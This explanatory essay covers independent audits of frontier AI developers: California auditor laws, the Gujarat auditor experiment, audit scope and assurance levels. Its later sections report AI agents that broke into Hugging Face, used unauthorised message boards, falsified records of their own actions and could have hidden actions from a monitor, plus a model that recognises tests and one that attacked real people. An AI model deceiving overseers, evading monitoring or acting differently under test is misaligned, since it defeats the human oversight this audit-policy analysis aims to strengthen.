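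The controls have already stopped one product. Around the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to press ahead without permission. OpenAI gave something up by cancelling the release, but the decision was fairly easy, since the predecessor was less than a month old and, according to chief executive Sam Altman, users would not have liked the new model.

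### Whether staff can talk to outsiders

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute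 over AI risks*, the three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for that. It declined to describe the breach, saying employment matters are generally private.

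Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the researchers have a grievance and OpenAI has an interest in its own version. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and privacy may prevent it from defending itself in public. But the effect on everyone else at OpenAI hardly depends on who is right. An engineer who has read Korbak's account and doesn't know what he did wrong will be careful about what they tell the next evaluator, and the auditor will lose the candid testimony that Homewood and colleagues described.

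California's SB 53 protects only some staff who raise safety concerns. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the statute. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company, so a report to a private evaluator such as METR is not covered under the statute. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

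The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi, a critic of the company, calls those rules a key early test. An audit contract could go further by letting the auditor speak to any employee in private and requiring the company to give the board committee written reasons before it dismisses anyone who has recently dealt with the auditor. The company could still dismiss a leaker, but it would have to show the committee its evidence.

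The terms that OpenAI agreed with four outside assessors in November are more restrictive. One assessor, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of published reports, but it also means Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm what its staff said, and in a small team the company may easily guess who said it.

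### How companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept these commitments. The researchers used the original wording to split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

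The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared safety information with the government. The worst result was for protecting model weights, the files that anyone would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

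One indicator was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with documented resources or authority and found one at only two companies, Google and Inflection. In 2026 the signatories of the White House accord again promised to "empower an internal team". The text, as reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), again doesn't define what that means.

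These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company can score zero because it published nothing, and it has good reason to be discreet about how it guards its weights. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking partly because many of them build no image or audio models and so met the requirement automatically. The scores also can't show what the commitments changed, since the companies might have done the same things anyway. The study's clearest finding is that the commitments were designed without any arrangement for monitoring, so two years later even a careful team could not establish whether the companies had kept them.

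Companies also report on themselves. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the company's progress on promises from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Those are different commitments, so the two accounts can't be compared point by point. But a company that writes its own progress report chooses what to include, while a fixed list of indicators also shows what is missing.

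A more recent promise was specific enough to check. On 12 September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, Altman promised that independent evaluators would work inside OpenAI with the access of an employee. Two months later, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are well regarded, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their projects are short pilots without access to the company's internal messaging. None of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Yet OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise by early December, though it calls this a first phase and may still do so.

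### Self-regulation under competition

The best argument for leaving all this to the companies is speed. OpenAI published its safety-case guidelines eight days after the September incident, faster than any standards committee could have. Its staff also knew exactly which assumption had failed, while a regulator would have had to ask them. Cato adds that companies can choose a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for a government to license one. Wang and colleagues, who are not strong supporters of voluntary measures, acknowledge that such measures let companies try different approaches and pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble.

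Safety measures are expensive, and rivals don't have to pay for them. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and Help Net Security also reports significant research delays. OpenAI argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi observed that the decision left Anthropic in a strong position.

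OpenAI still paused twice in three months, which shows that competition does not always prevent a company from pausing. But both pauses followed incidents that the company had to explain in public, one of them a break-in at another company, and cancelling the model spared its customers a worse product. Self-regulation is most credible in cases like these, where a failure is visible or hurts the company's own sales, and least credible where the harm would fall on strangers and nobody outside would learn that the company had skipped a precaution.

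Companies can reduce the competitive penalty by agreeing on common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and nuclear operators have long reviewed each other's plants. A law can also bind developers that stay out of such a body. It could leave the choice of controls to the company but require a checking team that reports directly to independent directors. It could also protect employees who speak to the auditor and require the company to send serious findings to a regulator. The accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put their four layers into law. Since they have already promised to build them, such a law would require little more of them and would mainly affect the companies that didn't sign.

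## Deciding who may audit, and who pays

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same people again. A government that wants auditors to be more independent has to decide what they must know, who licenses, selects and pays them, and what other ties they may have to the company. It also has to decide who checks their work and when they lose their licence.

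### What an auditor has to know

Suppose Corvid's chemistry model is due for an audit. The team needs someone who knows enough chemistry to recognise a dangerous answer, someone who is good at getting round filters, someone who can read access logs, and someone who can interview engineers and notice when their account doesn't match the minutes. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, CDT's guidelines for policymakers add privacy, mental health and bias to the list of specialisms, and call for auditors to examine the incentives inside the company. Hardly anyone can do all of this, so it makes sense to set requirements for the team as a whole, as California has done.

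Existing credentials mostly concern how a company is run. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Individuals can take an exam such as Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors. Someone who passes should be able to establish whether Corvid's executive saw the test results before signing, but the certificate isn't evidence that they could get a nerve-agent recipe past Corvid's filter.

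People who test models have begun to write their own professional rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It doesn't include a test of evaluators' skill. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for their profession. They urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give access to several groups instead of one.

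Too few people are qualified to audit frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law relies on things that do not yet exist, including certified assessors. Frontier developers want to hire the same people who could test their models, and usually offer them more money. A demanding entrance exam would leave almost nobody to do the audits, but an easy one would admit consultancies without the necessary expertise. Separate licences for testing laboratories and general auditors, which Buck's argument supports, would ease the shortage.

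### Registration, designation and licences

California was the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) contain the full texts.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state sets up | A public registry of AI auditors | A designation, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk |
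| Who needs it | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit | Nobody; auditors may apply |
| What the auditor submits | Business details, the laws it audits under, any certifications, its working procedures | Evidence of competence, and the tests and methods it proposes to use |
| Deadline in the law | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

To register under AB 1405, an auditor files its information and pays a fee. It does not have to prove its competence, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Once registered, the auditor must assign a competent team, follow recognised standards where they exist, and report both what it found and what it could not examine. It must keep its reports and the evidence behind them for at least ten years, so investigators could find out after an accident what the auditor had seen.

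The law applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator probably doesn't need to register to check promises made to the White House, or to do its own research on how well a model writes malware. Accountants also get an easier route, because a licensed accounting firm that follows its own profession's rules counts as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence and reporting. Accountants have long experience with independence rules, but following those rules doesn't show whether a firm understands models.

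Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, though Illinois does, under a law its governor signed in July. SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to volunteer, because an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An early version would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. The legislature was right to drop that presumption while nobody knows how good the audits will be. It also dropped a plan, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, for a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards. Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency, a general administrative body, will work from standards that others have written.

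Nine days after signing, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the dates forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the registry the same year (a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December for the registry). The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029.

The order also convened four outside experts, and the agency published a report in November after consulting them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends replacing voluntary designation with compulsory licences, which the state could revoke from auditors who lack independence or technical skill. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training as well as before release. The licensed organisations would turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators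 unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported. All of this needs new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, though he singled out incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Other states are considering licences. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a bill in early 2027. A proposal in New York would require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

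A registry is cheap to join and lets newcomers in, which helps when auditors are scarce, but a bad auditor stays on it until somebody complains. Licensing screens auditors beforehand, if the licensing body can tell good ones from bad ones. That takes expert staff, and StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reported on a survey in which many state AI leaders lacked staff, funding and authority. The agency responsible for the 2025 version of AB 1405 estimated that even that bill, which only enrolled auditors, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Building separate licensing offices in several states for the same handful of auditors would be wasteful. The states could share one office, or accept each other's licences, until the federal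 government licenses auditors itself.

### Government staff as auditors

A government could also have its own staff audit developers. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than creating a new private industry. Officials don't depend on developers for business. They can also use classified intelligence and the state's own weapons experts, which a private firm can't easily do.

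Khan acknowledges that the government currently lacks methods for testing the models, people with the developers' skills, and access to the models themselves. The law can require developers to give access, which private auditors need as much as officials do. Skilled people are harder to find. A permanent team of twenty at each of five developers would take 100 people, a tiny number for a government but a large share of those who can do the work. A civil service would have to pay them well above its normal scale.

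Political pressure is a further worry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it prefers private auditors under federal oversight. Recent changes at CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, show why people worry. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, expects Congress to ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

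But a president who can pressure inspectors can also pressure the office that accredits private auditors. Private auditors are better protected mainly if they can publish their findings without permission from the company or the government. A sensible division of labour would have officials test for weapons and cyberattack capabilities, where secret knowledge matters most, and have private auditors check the company's records and controls. That would also require fewer officials.

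### When the company chooses and pays

Most private auditors work for the company they audit. This arrangement offers the speed that Cato values and lets the company keep out anyone it doesn't trust with its secrets. An evaluator chosen by the company can still publish unwelcome news, as METR did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Auditors may soften their findings to keep a client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators and asks what they avoid saying to be let back in. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

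SB 813 only partly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. An independent verification organization may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. Suppose an AI company, Corvid, pays its auditor $2 million whether the report is good or bad. The contract is lawful, but the auditor knows that Corvid will choose an auditor again next year. If Corvid is one of only six possible clients, the auditor could lose a sixth of its market by writing a harsh report.

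### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain highly polluting plants have had to commission outside audits since 1996. Auditors measure air and water pollution three times a year and send a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill.

The system had a poor reputation. According to Greenstone (2013), the regulator didn't trust the audits enough to base heavy penalties on them. Plants even asked the High Court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator made no use of the reports. (The court refused.)

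Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform over two years. They worked with the regulator and took a sample of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 233 of them got a new system, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. The new system had four parts:

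1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements for a random 20% of the audits.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

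The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a moderate effect equal to about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures.

J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat afterwards adopted random assignment and rechecking for its audits. According to a grant record on Grantome, the state adopted central payment too. The same record describes a related study in which more frequent government inspections improved compliance only modestly and at a high cost. At least in Gujarat, fixing the auditors' incentives was more effective than sending more inspectors.

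The experiment has limits even as evidence about factories. The plants got all the parts of the reform together, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each part contributed. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, as the blog gulzar05 (2017) points out. The experiment therefore didn't test whether industry would tolerate paying into such a pool.

### Six clients instead of 473

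The lesson should carry over to AI, because auditors have a reason to please whoever can replace them, whether they measure smoke or read incident logs. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could act on an accurate report, and AI audits need such a regulator just as much.

Random assignment protects auditors' independence less in a small market. If three qualified auditors serve six developers and the regulator draws lots every year, any given auditor has an 87% chance of working at any given developer at least once within five years. The auditor no longer depends on the company for the next contract, but will probably need its cooperation again and may hope for a job there. Frequent draws also waste knowledge, because an auditor may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models, whereas a technician can sample an unfamiliar chimney on the first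 day. Assigning each auditor for a single term of about three years, with no immediate renewal, would keep more of that knowledge and still prevent the company from rewarding a mild report with another contract.

Rechecking is easier when there are few clients. With six audits a year, a random fifth is only about one, so the regulator could recheck part of every audit instead. But rechecking only works for findings that have a right answer. A second team can rerun Corvid's 1,000 requests or compare the time of an alert with the time of a shutdown, but no measurement can show that the auditor was wrong to conclude that Corvid's safeguards were good enough. A bonus for accuracy would therefore have to depend on the factual parts of the report. For the auditor's judgments, the regulator could ask two auditors to assess the same evidence separately and publish where they disagree.

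The biggest difference is access, because a plant can't easily hide its chimney from an auditor on site, while an AI developer decides which logs, models and people an auditor sees. The developer may also be less helpful to an auditor it did not choose. Assigning auditors without giving them a legal right to see the evidence could therefore make audits more independent but less informative.

There are already proposals along the lines of the Gujarat reform. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign the auditors to developers. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment. California's November report goes less far and recommends only that the state consider assigning auditors itself. (It also proposes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to a public computing service, not to a pool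 for auditors.)

The Federation's fee would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its audit could leave. If six developers paid equal shares, that would remove a sixth of the budget. A compulsory levy would prevent this. It should rise with a developer's size, since a flat fee would be trivial for Google but a burden for a company that had only just reached the frontier.

### Free computing, old employers and new jobs

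An auditor can still depend on a company that doesn't pay its fee. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The work relied on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but OpenAI could have refused the credits, and METR would then have had to find the money or read far less of the evidence. A pooled fund for auditors should therefore cover computing as well as salaries, and auditors should be able to repeat some of their analysis with another company's model.

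AB 1405 forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie on its own. The law doesn't mention free credits, so the agency should address them in its regulations. Auditors also may not assess their own work, so a consultancy that designed Corvid's monitoring system could not audit that system the following year.

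The law's 12-month cooling-off period applies only to people who move from the audited company to the auditor. If an engineer leaves Corvid for an auditor, the auditor can't assign them to audit work they were materially responsible for at Corvid during the previous 12 months. Someone working on Corvid's audit may not seek or accept a job there while taking part in the audit, but can apply the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after completing an audit, but the final law left that out.

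The missing rule would cover auditors who take jobs at developers they have audited, which is more worrying than developers' employees becoming auditors. A former employee may go easy on old colleagues, but also knows where to look for problems. An auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be agreeable throughout the audit, and frontier developers can pay enough to make that incentive strong. A ban could deter good people from becoming auditors, since the most interesting alternative jobs are at the companies they audit. It would deter fewer of them if it lasted 12 months and applied only to people with a senior role in the audit, and only to the company they audited. The audit firm could also pay them more to make up for the restriction.

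### Checking the auditors, and removing them

California has few ways to detect a poor audit. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and auditors' employees who make them are protected, but the law doesn't require routine inspections. IVOs must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods and sources of funding, which would reveal a change of sponsor but not a careless test. The US board that oversees the auditors of public companies inspects the largest firms every year. With so few AI auditors, a state could afford annual inspections too, including a detailed review of a sample of the files auditors keep for ten years.

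Other auditors can help with this if they can see the work. Siegel Singh wants evaluators to share their results so others can judge the quality. If publishing the results would be unsafe, a second licensed auditor could read the file in confidence.

An auditor can lose its registration for any violation of AB 1405, after written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is an accountant, the agency refers the case to the accountancy board for investigation. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending and terminating IVOs. These must cover failure to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence.

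A regulator will find these powers difficult to use while there are few auditors. If a state has three and removes one, the other two have to take on its clients, and the audits may be late. The regulator may therefore hesitate to remove an auditor, and an auditor who knows this has less to fear. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on the books of the energy company Enron, large companies had only four big auditors left to choose from. A regulator needs smaller penalties that don't shrink the market, such as a fine, a ban on the individuals responsible or the loss of one client. It could also keep a few government testers in reserve to take over an audit at short notice, which would make the threat to remove an auditor more believable.

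## Carrying out an audit of a frontier developer

Auditors have to check a company's promises and reach a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. They first decide which claims to test, which parts of the company to examine and how much access they need. Then they gather and assess evidence, report their findings, and check that the company has fixed any problems. An audit can fail at any of these steps, and a careful reader can often spot the failure in the published report.

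### Turning promises into claims

Companies like to make promises that no evidence could contradict. Corvid, the imaginary developer with the chemistry model, says it has "robust safeguards against chemical misuse". The auditor has to turn that into statements that could prove false, such as:

- The filter blocks at least 99% of the dangerous requests in a set that Corvid has never seen.
- The filter was on for every outside customer from 1 March to 31 August.
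- Staff answered every priority alert within 30 minutes.

To write such a list, the auditor needs Corvid's safety framework, the relevant law and, where Corvid's own promises are trivial, an outside standard. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise Corvid can see a score of 96% and argue that 95% was always the sensible pass mark. Readers should be suspicious if the claims in an audit report sound like the company's marketing, or if the pass mark first appears next to the score.

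### Setting the scope

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and an auditor of Corvid could make one in several ways. They might test the public chatbot while an unfiltered version runs for a pharmaceutical customer. They might test the model in June, before Corvid gives it a web browser in July. They might find the customer login secure while the files that contain the model sit on a poorly guarded research server. A thief who copied those files could run the model without any filter.

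The audit should cover the company's unreleased models, its own use of them, its security and how it makes decisions. For the models, the auditor needs a full inventory, and records of computing use to check whether any are missing. For internal use, the auditor needs a list of what the company's AI agents may do without asking permission. Assessing security requires access logs and the results of attempted break-ins, and assessing decision-making requires meeting minutes, release checklists and the names of people who can overrule decisions.

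In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that reviewing a company periodically is much more promising than reviewing one model at its release, at least for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. METR had just tried the periodic approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in earlier reviews.

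METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much narrower. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had encouraged this behavior.

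The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which, according to The Decoder, METR had called a central question for such investigations. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, and nearly all the evidence came from a single week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after that week.

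The result is good evidence of what the agents did that week but hardly any evidence of whether OpenAI's controls were adequate. Readers can see this because the three researchers listed what they had left out. Many audit reports have no such list, so their readers may assume that the auditor looked at everything.

### AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how long they have, what they can see and how much they must rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached. The levels refer to three kinds of access to a model. *Black-box* access lets an auditor send the model requests and read its answers, *white-box* access also lets them examine its internal workings, and *grey-box* access falls in between.

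| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
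| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits by separate teams | Very little, though a completely new method of cheating could still succeed | Several million dollars a year |

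At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that staff followed the release rules, which can also reveal sloppiness and cherry-picked results. Audits at either level are unlikely to expose deliberate fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including a large secret training run. AAL-4 is for cases where even a determined cheat must not succeed, such as an agreement between rival states.

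Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and agreeing on methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but guessed that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Much of what is missing is technical, such as logs that nobody can secretly alter, and a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing.

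An AAL-1 audit can miss failures even when the company is honest, because the auditor relies on the company's statements. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During those months, the company would have told an auditor in good faith that the filters were working. An auditor has to check the logs to find such a gap, so AAL-2 is a better minimum wherever a single failed safeguard could do great harm.

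Real reviews don't always fit one level. Brundage and colleagues count METR's (2025) review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The investigation at OpenAI used raw logs and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the researchers spent only six days on site.

### Access without leaks

Giving auditors more access increases the risk of leaks, and companies worry that evaluators will carry their methods to competitors. In a merger, a small "clean team" may read the other company's secrets in a closed room, while people who could profit from those secrets are kept out. An AI developer can use the same arrangement or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. The contract can also make auditors liable for leaks.

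OpenAI tried a strict version of this in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Despite these restrictions, they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

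Auditors need to protect their test questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among their questions and check later whether a new model has learned it. Software that hides each side's material from the other would be better still. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

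If Corvid refuses to hand over its August alert logs, the auditor can't know whether they contain trade secrets or evidence of a disaster. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, and an arbitrator should settle disputes. Otherwise a company with damaging logs would do better to withhold them. The audit report should list every refusal, since a reader who finds none can't tell whether the company was open or the auditor didn't ask.

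### Documents, interviews and tests

Corvid's policy requires staff to answer priority alerts within 30 minutes. The log shows that an alert at 2:10 on a Sunday morning went unanswered until 9:40. An engineer explains that nobody works on Saturday nights. The auditor needs all three sources to tell that Corvid missed its deadline because it has no Saturday night shift. An auditor who had only read the policy would have thought that all was well, and would have blamed one careless employee after reading only the log.

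The auditor, not the developer, should choose which records to examine, and should examine enough of them to have a good chance of finding any lapses. Suppose a developer released 40 updates last year and skipped the safety review for four. An auditor who checks five updates at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. If they check 20, the chance falls to about 5%. If the developer picks the sample, the auditor may see none of the four.

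The investigators at OpenAI had planned to stay for two days, and OpenAI gave them about 285 records of agents' activity that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that did something dramatic. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and by the end they had about 1,300 records. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the record of each message's author. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other auditors can use the same check if they have two sources that should agree.

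Two gaps remained. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, so they could read what it had done but could not test what it would do in other circumstances. OpenAI had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. Some agents had also found ways to falsify the record of their own actions. The team found false entries in about 7% of the records, all of them small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors of AI agents therefore need logs that the agents cannot alter.

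Auditors also have to be careful with AI assistants. The model that did much of the investigators' reading had itself taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" in an interview quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. An audit with more time could have people read a random sample of the material in full and measure how often the AI assistant is wrong.

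### When the model recognises the test

Safety tests are useful only if models behave in them roughly as they do in real use. UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

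The results in that 96% may still be informative, because a model can suspect a test and behave as usual. They might even be fairly representative if the model suspected a test just as often in real use. The auditor needs to know whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states on transcripts from its own behavioural tests, then had an AI judge rate them. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But the blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size of the effect, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse.

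During a test, a model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it assumes that no real person can get hurt. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, was taking a UK AISI test when it tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found in simulated repeats that it often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

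Auditors should give more weight to bad behaviour in a test than to good behaviour, because a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in one test scenario, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A regulator should not yet treat the improvement as proof that the fault is gone.

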